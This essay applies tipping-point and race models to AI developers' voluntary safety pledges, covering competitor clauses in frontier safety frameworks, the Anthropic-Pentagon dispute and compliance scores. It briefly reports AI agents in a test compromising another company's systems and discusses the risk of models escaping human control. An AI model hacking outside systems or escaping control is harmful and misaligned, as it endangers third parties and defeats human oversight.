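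Schelling observed that the risks of carrying a weapon depend on whether other people can see it, and that the choice to carry one may therefore become a prisoner's dilemma. A promise that a developer can break in secret creates a similar problem. Nobody blames a company for a breach that nobody discovers, so v drops out, and the company gains by breaking the promise whenever keeping it is any burden. Promises about internal security are exposed to this problem. A pause commitment in a published framework is less exposed, at least until a model reaches the danger line, because a company that wants to drop it usually has to rewrite the text in public.

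Nobody has measured v, c or L for a real developer. The example also ignores foresight and gives all rivals equal weight. It shows that cost and visibility are enough to produce a cascade, but not that they have produced one.

### When holding out becomes more rewarding

The formula assumes that a developer gains nothing by being among the last to keep its pledge. But a company that keeps a promise its rivals have dropped may attract customers and employees who care about that promise. Defecting from a pledge could therefore be an offsetting choice, one that becomes less attractive as more others make it (a strategic substitute, in economists' terms). Schelling mentions a similar case, in which shopkeepers would all like to be open on the day their competitors are closed.

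The model can include this by subtracting a reward hx, which grows with the share of rivals that have defected, from the cost of keeping the pledge. As long as h is smaller than L + v, the threshold becomes (v + p − c)/(L + v − h). With h at 4 for all six developers in the original table, A and B still defect, but C's threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Only 0.4 of its peers have defected, so C keeps its pledge and the cascade stops with four pledges intact. The thresholds of E and F rise above 1, so neither would defect even if everyone else had.

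In that example, defections still encourage further defections, but less strongly. If h is larger than L + v, each defection makes the next one less attractive. Suppose that among six identical developers, the first to defect gains 3, the second would gain 1, and a third would lose 1. Two then defect and four keep the pledge. If a third defected by mistake, one of the three would do better by returning to the pledge.

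Offsetting choices can therefore stall a cascade, but they tend to leave only some developers keeping the pledge. Schelling found that when people settle into such a mixture, everyone may be better off if more of them cooperate. The reward for keeping the pledge also disappears when every rival keeps it. A company that sells itself as the safe choice therefore has a commercial reason to want its rivals to be less safe, whatever its leaders hope for the industry.

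### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 Anthropic became this kind of holdout. The dispute was over limits on how a customer may use a model, not a pledge in a safety framework, so it tests the idea only indirectly. But Anthropic's losses and gains from holding out are publicly documented.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and gave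 it three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Anthropic responded that no amount of punishment would change its position, which made any later retreat more embarrassing.

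If Hegseth was right about the other vendors, Anthropic was nearly alone. Its rivals' willingness made Anthropic both easy to replace (Lx in the formula) and conspicuous (hx).

Anthropic had held a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Other agencies also left, and PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* reports that the State Department switched its chatbot from Claude to OpenAI. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, executives said in court filings in March that they expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from defence contracts. They also said that talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million had run into trouble, one financial technology customer had halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 business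 customers had raised concerns. The finance chief said Anthropic could lose multiple billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

The executives gave these figures in a lawsuit in which they needed to show harm. Four days before the company sued, its chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected, because it covered only the use of Claude in direct connection with Pentagon contracts. Both statements can be true, since a legally narrow designation may still frighten customers. The district court found in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the government's measures would cripple Anthropic.

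Consumers reacted in the opposite way. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported data from the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal just after the government had shut Anthropic out, and on 28 February US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher than the day before. Claude's daily US downloads roughly doubled in two days, and its in-app subscription revenue rose by about 60%. On 2 March Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

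These percentages make the shift look larger than it was. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, and it had only about 2% fewer daily US users than a week earlier. Claude had also been gaining before the refusal. It ranked 124th in Apple's US app store on 28 January and had reached the twenties by 22 February, so the refusal accounts for only the last part of its climb to first place. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on the business unclear. Eight months later, Anthropic was still warning investors that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases, however the litigation ended (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei's reputation*).

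Holding out brought a reward, but it came from different people than the losses did. Many consumers admired the refusal, while officials punished it and some business customers backed away to avoid trouble. A single measure of visibility doesn't capture this difference. A developer that sells mostly to governments and large companies might see very little of the reward. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare the extra subscriptions with the lost contracts, and one episode can't show whether the reward grows as more rivals give way.

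The reaction against OpenAI fits the formula poorly. The factor (1 − x) implies safety in numbers, so OpenAI should have attracted little blame for agreeing to terms that most vendors had never questioned. The comparison is loose, because signing a contract isn't the same as breaking a pledge. Still, a well-known holdout probably gave users both a standard to judge OpenAI by and an alternative to switch to. Google's Gemini, which had no part in the talks, also gained downloads over the same period. Blame seems to have depended more on who was in the news that weekend than on how many companies had accepted similar terms. If so, a prominent holdout can make defecting more damaging for the companies that come after it.

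Most of the damage Anthropic described came from the government's retaliation, not from the loss of one contract. The district court stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and ruled in August that the wider measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a different law. Huamani (2026) explained in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Nolan reported that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In the formula, officials can penalise a company only for breaking a promise, but here they penalised one for keeping its limits, which has the same effect as raising c.

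Anthropic kept these limits at great expense, but according to the Future of Life Institute, it has weakened its pause commitment. A company therefore has a separate threshold for each pledge. The two limits ruled out a few uses and were easy to explain to the public. A pause could cost far more, and few customers would notice if the promise to pause disappeared from a long technical document.

### Do the most visible companies keep more of their promises?

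If visibility makes companies keep their pledges, the most closely watched companies should have the best records. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) provides the broadest comparison. It examines the eight White House commitments, which seven companies signed in July 2023 and nine more accepted later.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations or has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, gave enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. On average, companies earned 52% of the points.

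| Signed | Companies | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | Inflection 36.7%, OpenAI 83.3% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 42.5% | Several at 36.7%, IBM 53.3% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% | |

The paper's individual scores average 71.4% for the first group, not 69.0%, but the gap between the groups is large either way. Extra time is unlikely to explain much of it, since the second group signed only two months later and had at least 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. Some of the later signatories mostly don't develop models, so they have little to do to keep a promise to protect unreleased model weights, and they score few points for it.

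Visibility, size or money could also explain the gap. Six of the first seven signatories are among the largest or best-funded AI developers, and they had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, was a much smaller start-up and scored below the second group's average, so early signing by itself evidently did little. But Inflection was also less well known and less wealthy than the other six, so its score can't separate the effect of visibility from that of size or money.

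Other comparisons suggest that size and wealth don't fully explain the scores. OpenAI and Anthropic were far smaller than Amazon and Meta at the time, yet both scored 83.3% while Amazon and Meta scored 66.7%. Apple, one of the world's richest and most famous companies, came last, although it had less than six months between signing and scoring. AI is the whole business of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the public judges them almost entirely on how they handle it. That fits an explanation based on visibility, if visibility means attention to a company's conduct on AI and not general fame. It fits Wang and colleagues' explanation equally well.

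The scoring method somewhat favours large AI developers. It measures what companies disclose, and a company with a big policy staff can publish more. One of the 30 points also went mainly to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The six top scorers were the only signatories that belonged to it.

Comparing different promises made by the same companies avoids the problem of size and wealth. If visibility matters, companies should do better on promises that outsiders can check. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, while the average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. This gap supports the prediction less strongly than it appears to, because a company that protects its weights well without saying so also scores zero. The scores for outside reporting of security flaws avoid this problem. Anyone can check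 that promise, because a company has to advertise a reward for finding flaws if it wants people to claim it. Even so, the average was only 34%, and eight companies scored zero.

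## Clauses that let a developer relax when a rival does

Companies usually have reasons to hide their thresholds, but several frontier developers have published something close to one. A competitor clause is a provision in a safety framework that ties a developer's safeguards to what its rivals do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found some form of the idea in at least six of thirteen frameworks. (Their count includes one from the Shanghai AI Lab, which METR's list of twelve companies leaves out.)

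The clauses that allow a developer to lower its safeguards use words like "might" and "could", so they mark the earliest point at which it can retreat without breaking its own rules. The developer may still hold on past that point, so a clause isn't quite a threshold. But a clause probably makes retreat less embarrassing, because a company that announced its conditions in advance can claim to have kept its word. Under the strict definition of defection used here, a developer defects as soon as it makes its pause depend on rivals, even if it never uses the clause.

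### The clauses and their dates

The first such clause appeared in Anthropic's original policy of September 2023, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

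The October 2024 version was much broader. It said Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards in a scenario where another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world. The clause no longer required the rival to be malicious or Anthropic to consult a government first. Anthropic did promise to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government for regulation. The clause remained in force until February 2026.

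Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, had no clause about competitors. In its second, published in February 2025, the company warned that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September 2025 but kept other comparisons with rivals. The April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), lets Google consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. It can also accept a level of security that matches that of comparable models. For models that could speed up AI research, Google keeps the security comparison but does not list rivals' safeguards among its considerations for release.

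OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may lower its safeguards in a given area if another developer has a model with "High" or "Critical" capability there and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

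In a less conspicuous part of the same framework, OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group also consider the baseline risk from other companies' dangerous models when it assesses the safeguards for any release. That part does not repeat the conditions about public acknowledgement and staying ahead of the rival.

OpenAI's clause still appears to be in force. In May 2026 the company published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations. Its rules for accepting risk make no exception for rivals' conduct, but OpenAI said in the same document that it would also keep using the Preparedness Framework. In August the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and in September it was still applying that framework to a new model.

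The first frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published in February 2025, refer more loosely to what else is available. A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Microsoft compares its models with other tools, including open-weights models (those that anyone can download), and Amazon asks whether a model gives a material advantage over "other publicly available research or existing tools". Williams and colleagues recorded this wording in October 2025 and found it unclear how Meta applies its test. In these three frameworks, the comparison affects whether a model counts as dangerous. If a company decides its model adds nothing new, the model doesn't need the safeguard, so the company never has to announce that it is relaxing one.

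| Clause | In force | What triggers it | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's emergency clause | September 2023 to October 2024 | One reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions after consulting governments |
| Anthropic's wider clause | October 2024 to February 2026 | One developer at or near a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its required safeguards |
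| Google DeepMind's field-wide condition | February to September 2025 | What organisations across the field do | May not adopt its own protocols |
| OpenAI's clause | Since April 2025 | One developer with a dangerous model and weaker safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must stay above the rival |
| Google's comparisons | In the text of April 2026 | Similar public models with weak safeguards or security | May accept weaker protection |
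| Appendix A of Anthropic's policy | Since February 2026 | A clear lead, or strong safeguards at all relevant rivals | Must meet a higher standard, and delay if necessary |

### One careless rival, or many

In Schelling's model, people react to the makeup of their group. Google DeepMind's condition of February 2025 came closest to this. Its commitment could depend on what organisations across the field did, so one careless company among many careful ones would have given it little reason to relax that commitment. Google DeepMind never said what share of organisations would matter.

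OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's clause of 2024 depend on a single rival. Suppose that a developer has five rivals with equally dangerous models, and that we score each rival's safeguards from 0 to 10. Four score 8 and one scores 2. The share of rivals with weak safeguards is 0.2, which is too small to move a developer that waits for half the field. A developer with a one-rival clause can ignore the share and look only at the lowest score,

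min(8, 8, 8, 8, 2) = 2.

It may therefore relax at once. The answer would be the same if it had fifty rivals and 49 of them scored 8.

If all six developers had such clauses, the reckless one would release the other five from their pledges at the same moment. A single holdout could break the chain in Granovetter's riot, but under one-rival clauses, persuading one hesitant developer to hold on would preserve only that developer's pledge, because the others are reacting to the reckless firm.

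A reckless firm whose models are well behind the frontier doesn't release other developers from their commitments, although Anthropic's 2024 clause also covered companies that were about to catch up. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival also limits how far safeguards can weaken. Developers bound by that promise can't keep undercutting one another, because each must stay more protective than the company whose conduct it cites. In the example, though, they could all drop from 8 to 3.

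### How Appendix A reverses the starting point

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its policy the commitment to pause whatever its rivals did. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, not even a team backed by a leading state, will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone, but it plans ambitious research on security, detailed logs of its internal AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports.

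Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", lists the situations in which Anthropic will do more. The two strongest commitments concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to increase further.

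If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors also have such models or soon will, and there is strong evidence that all of them can make the same argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can. If just one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

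Under the older clauses, a developer kept strong safeguards unless it had a reason to lower them, whereas under Appendix A, Anthropic follows its own plan unless it has a reason to go further. The difference matters most when Anthropic knows little about its rivals. The older clauses would have kept the safeguards in place in that case, but now neither of the two strongest commitments applies. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they do.

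Neither commitment applies when rivals are close behind and at least one of them lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it has not promised to. In the example with scores of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2, the careless rival would keep Anthropic's second commitment from taking effect. One such firm can therefore release every developer that has a one-rival clause and keep a developer with an all-rivals clause from becoming bound.

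The two strongest commitments apply when a pause would lose Anthropic relatively little business, either because no rival is close enough to take its customers or because rivals carry similar burdens. This fits the earlier formula, where competitive losses make a pledge harder to keep. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that honesty about such constraints is better, on balance, than commitments a company won't follow. But GovAI worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Whether the rewrite lost anything depends on whether Anthropic would have paused alone under the old text, which nobody outside the company can know.

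### The argument from marginal risk

Companies defend competitor clauses by appealing to marginal risk, the amount by which a model raises risk above some baseline. Rivals affect marginal risk only if the baseline includes their models. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline when it asks whether a model gives novices more help with biological weapons than the tools of 2021 did. If the baseline is instead a competitor's model, a rival that releases a dangerous model with few safeguards lowers the marginal risk of everyone else's models without making them any safer.

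The argument is easiest to accept for misuse. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, a developer prevents little harm by guarding its own. Anthropic justified its 2024 clause by claiming that it would then add little to the risk. OpenAI argued that its safeguards could achieve less if a rival was careless. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic goes further and argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

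Williams and colleagues grant that the basic reasoning seems sensible, but they add a motive that the frameworks don't state, which is to avoid the competitive disadvantage of safeguards. They also point out that the reasoning would sound odd in other fields, since an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. The closest parallel they found is in biological research, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus may add little risk, but those laboratories operate under strict oversight.

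Their most telling example is someone who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without their mine. Some courts would still hold all five liable. Companies that look only at their marginal contributions can each find that they added nothing to a harm they caused together.

### Judging a rival's model from outside

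Even if the argument from marginal risk is sound, a developer has to get several facts right before relying on it. Williams and colleagues set out the steps, and an error at any of them can lead the developer to relax when it shouldn't.

The developer must first establish that the rival's model has reached the dangerous level of capability. Companies find this hard even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. A rival's model is harder to assess because the published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. OpenAI has treated its own models as past a danger level when it couldn't rule that out, which leads to stronger safeguards. If it judged a rival's model the same way, it would be more likely to conclude that it could weaken its own safeguards.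 OpenAI's clause guards against this by requiring it to "rigorously confirm" the rival's capability, if OpenAI applies the requirement strictly.

The developer must then establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and testing the finished model won't reveal everything the rival did before release. Two companies can also get equal protection from quite different methods. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can measure the strength of their own safeguards well enough to compare them with anyone else's. Secrecy can hold back a cascade by hiding breaches, but it may also start one if it hides a careful rival's safeguards and makes that rival look careless.

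Finally, the developer must judge that relaxing would not meaningfully raise total risk. For misuse, this holds only if criminals know about the rival's unguarded model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both models together. An attacker may know only the more famous product, so weakening its safeguards could make an attack more likely even if a worse-guarded model already exists. The condition fails more clearly for accidents, because a second chatbot that sometimes gives harmful advice to people in a mental health crisis harms additional people. It is even harder to meet for the risk that a model escapes human control, because two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping present a combined chance of about 2%, and more if escaped models help each other.

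A developer that makes a mistake at any of these steps can create the condition it wrongly thought had been met. Suppose A wrongly concludes that B's safeguards are weak and lowers its own. A now has a capable model on the market with weak safeguards. When C examines A, it correctly finds that the condition in its own clause has been met. C then relaxes its safeguards, and a cascade has started even though no firm was reckless.

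A clause that a single careless rival can trigger makes such false starts much more likely. Suppose a developer has five careful rivals and, to use an invented figure, a 5% chance of misjudging each one as careless. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false start is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the clause requires at least three rivals to appear careless, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', and that commercial pressure may strengthen this bias. Such errors would tend to occur together, which would make waiting for three rivals less reliable than calculated here.

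### Sudden collapse and slow erosion

Williams and colleagues foresaw two ways the clauses could erode safety standards even if every company assessed its rivals perfectly. One is a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible developer in effect sets the standard for the industry. When it defects, the others quickly lower their safeguards to keep up. This resembles tipping in its speed, but when the clauses depend on one rival, the share of defectors does not matter.

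The slower route is the "boiling frog", in which each company makes a change that adds only a little risk. Each change looks reasonable against the current baseline, then becomes part of the baseline for the next company. If ten changes each raise total risk by 2%, the total rises by about 22%, though no company considered its own change meaningful. The Frontier Model Forum, to which several of these developers belong, warned in 2025 that relying on marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

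Meta's framework shows how safeguards could begin to weaken slowly. When Meta decides how to release a model below its critical threshold, it weighs the model's benefits as well as its risks, and Williams and colleagues note that this may incline it towards weaker safeguards. Companies that use Meta's models as a baseline could then lower their own safeguards, even though Meta had broken no promise. This kind of decline can happen without a tipping point, and observers might find no single date on which the pledges failed.

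Williams and colleagues considered both routes plausible unless a regulator or some other body stepped in. They did not estimate how likely either was, and they argued from the wording of the clauses and the incentives behind them because no developer had yet provided a test case.

### No public use so far

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. The evidence is best for OpenAI, because it promised to announce any use of its clause. It had an obvious occasion to use the clause in 2026 with its new model, Astra. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after AI agents in an earlier test compromised another company's systems and early signs suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as OpenAI's first with "Critical" capability and justified its release by the strength of OpenAI's own safeguards, without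 appealing to anything a rival had done.

Anthropic never announced that it was using its 2024 clause, which allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival did, but instead replaced the whole policy. The new text describes a situation in which careful developers pause while careless ones press ahead, and says that this "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Using the old clause would have required Anthropic to identify a rival at or near a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, while replacing the policy required only its board's approval. The conditions in a competitor clause restrain a company less than they seem to when the company can change the text this easily.

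The current policy attaches some conditions to marginal-risk arguments. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. If Anthropic relies on the argument even partly while industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

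The lack of announcements is weaker evidence about Google. Google compares its models with others as part of its ordinary decision about whether a risk is acceptable, so it could rely on a rival's weak safeguards without invoking a special clause.

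## Few, unequal and forward-looking firms

Schelling's neighbourhoods and Granovetter's crowds are large enough for the share of people who have acted to rise almost smoothly. There are far fewer frontier developers. Six companies signed the White House Accord, so each has five peers, and the share of those peers that has defected can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Schelling pointed out a similar constraint in housing. Even if an area is 10% black, the share of black neighbours for a white resident with one neighbour on each side can only be 0, 50% or 100%.

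With steps this large, some changes in a threshold have no effect and others determine the outcome. In the six-developer example, B has a threshold of 0.1 and drops its pledge after A does, because 0.2 of its peers have then dropped theirs. Cutting B's fixed cost from 3 to 2.1 raises its threshold to 0.19, and B still drops its pledge. Cutting the cost to 1.9 raises the threshold to 0.21, and B and the four developers behind it keep their pledges.

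The slope test for a tipping point doesn't help here because six thresholds are too few to form a smooth curve. An analyst has to consider the developers one at a time to predict the outcome.

### One firm can outweigh the others

The formula behind that example gives every rival equal weight. Suppose instead that A is a small company and B gives it only a twentieth of the total weight, perhaps because few of B's customers would consider switching to it. When A defects, B sees a share of 0.05 instead of 0.2, which is below its threshold, so it keeps its pledge. The other four have higher thresholds and keep theirs too, so only A defects.

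The same defection spreads faster if A is the market leader. Suppose A carries half the weight for every other developer, and the remaining half is split equally among that developer's other four peers. A's defection now takes B and C past their thresholds together. D and E then see a share of 0.75 and follow, and F goes last. The collapse takes three rounds after A's defection instead of five. The effect of one developer in six dropping its pledge therefore depends heavily on which developer it is.

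In *Social Reinforcement*, Heal and Kunreuther (2007) studied tipping in small groups of unequal members. They define a tipping set as a group whose switch from one choice to another makes switching the best response for everyone else. In one example, ten agents choose between two options, and the tipping set has a single member. One option, which can stand for keeping a pledge, gives each agent a payoff equal to the number of others who choose it. The other gives agent 1 a fixed payoff of 0.91, agent 2 twice that, and so on up to 9.1 for agent 10.

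If all ten keep the pledge, each gets 9. Agent 10 can get 9.1 by leaving. Agent 9 would then get 8 by staying and 8.19 by leaving, so it leaves too. Agent 8 would then get 7 by staying and 7.28 by leaving. The process continues down to agent 1, which ends with 0.91 instead of 9. Agent 10 gains 0.1 and everyone else loses. Heal and Kunreuther call this entrapment, after the economist Avinash Dixit's work on clubs that people join even though the club's existence makes them worse off.

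Agent 10 is also the only one who could bring all the others back by returning alone. But it would end up with 9 instead of 9.1, so it has no reason to return. In a group like this, persuading nine of the ten members to support the pledge achieves nothing if the tenth is the one whose choice determines what the others do.

### What a developer expects its rivals to do

Schelling's residents respond to the current mix of neighbors, while a company's board is more likely to consider what its rivals will do next. In the six-developer example, looking ahead in this way can change the outcome.

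Suppose each developer suffers an extra harm, H, in every year when all six have defected, for instance because a serious accident becomes more likely. Keeping its pledge lowers A's payoff by 3 a year. If A defects and the other five follow, nobody blames A any longer, so it gains the full 3 but bears H. If A is patient and foresees this, it therefore keeps its pledge when H is more than 3. None of the other five has a reason to defect first, so all six pledges survive.

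A has to be patient because the savings arrive before the harm. If one more developer defects each year, A saves 1 in the first year, then 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6 as the blame fades, and H begins only in the sixth year. To restrain A, H must exceed about 4.2 if A values each year's result at 90% of the previous year's, or about 44 if A values it at half.

A measure that works on short-sighted firms can also backfire when firms look ahead. With a short-sighted A, cutting B's fixed cost from 3 to 1 stopped the original collapse at A and preserved five pledges. A far-sighted A would see that its defection no longer leads to H. Keeping the pledge would then cost it 3 and breaking it only 2, so A would defect, and the measure would lose a pledge that A would otherwise have kept.

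H gives A a reason to keep its pledge only if A believes the others will keep theirs as long as it does. If A expects them all to defect anyway, it will suffer H whatever it decides, so it need only consider what it would lose by keeping its pledge. F is the most reluctant to defect, with a threshold of 0.9, but if it must decide now and expects all five rivals to defect this year, it has reason to defect while the actual share of defectors is still zero. If all six developers reason this way, they defect together, which makes each one's forecast correct.

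A developer may even want to break its pledge first if waiting would hurt it more. Suppose the first company to break its pledge loses 3 from bad publicity. A company that follows a year later loses only 1 from publicity, but another 5 from customers who have by then signed long contracts with the rival. A company that trusts its rival to keep the pledge keeps its own and loses nothing. A company that expects its rival to break the pledge next year would lose 3 by breaking its own now and 6 by waiting, so it breaks the pledge now.

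Frankel and Pauzner's *Expectations and the timing of neighborhood change* (2002) adds this kind of foresight to a model of a neighbourhood where moving is difficult. If conditions are fixed, residents' expectations determine whether the neighbourhood changes. If the area gradually becomes more attractive to outsiders, or small shocks keep altering its appeal, the only possible outcome is that residents leave as soon as outsiders would outbid them if everyone expected an immediate changeover. A pause commitment may resemble the neighbourhood that gradually becomes more attractive, since developers give up more by keeping it as models approach the danger line. If the result carries over, developers would drop the pledge as soon as a collapse could sustain itself, even if the pledge could have lasted longer.

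### An early model of the race

H was an invented number, but economists and philosophers have built models in which the shared harm comes from the race itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) is an influential early one. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity between the teams.

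Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of ruining its own victory. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ at 3 and e at 1, two teams take every precaution. Six teams choose a safety level of only 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity brings the six back to full safety.

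A 2026 model by the political economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn gives a similar result for the number of firms. As more firms enter the race, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

Neither finding amounts to tipping. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the model's result by repeatedly reducing safety a little in response to one another, which is closer to slow erosion than to sudden collapse. The model also has only one equilibrium for any given set of parameter values, so a change of mood among the teams can't move them from one stable outcome to another.

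### When racing and pacing can both last

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) presents a model that does have two stable outcomes. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. A safety level, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the safety level. If it goes above that level, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the chance may grow the further above the level the firm goes.

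A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, where α is larger than β. If both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose the two are level with each other and exactly at the safety level. If both pace, meaning that they advance at speed g along with safety, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they run no risk. For each unit of current profit, the whole future is then worth

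1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms live with a rate of disaster λ, which works like extra discounting. The future is worth

1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing pays at least as well when its denominator is no larger than the one for racing, so when r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β). Cancelling r and rearranging gives

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by slowing from full speed to g. In the full model the danger can rise during the race, so Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would leave the value of racing unchanged. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, the effective hazard must be at least 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster per year of racing.

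Below that level, only racing can last. A firm that breaks away from joint pacing is in the lead, so it earns at least as much as it would if both raced, which is already more than it earns when both pace. Above that level, pacing can last, but so can racing. A firm that slows down gives up α, and it recovers β only if its rival slows down too. A leader whose rival keeps racing gains by slowing down only if the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. The table sets α at 0.3 and β at 0.2.

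| Effective hazard (per year) | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

Faster safety progress moves both boundaries down. If g rises to 0.8, they fall to 0.02 and 0.06.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other as well as on their costs and the danger they face. With a constant hazard of 0.08 and a discount rate of 0.15, pacing is worth 10 to each firm and racing about 7.7, yet two firms that both expect a race will race. One way to sustain pacing is a grim trigger, a strategy in which both firms pace until either one races, then race forever. A single breach then ends pacing everywhere at once, instead of spreading step by step like Granovetter's riot.

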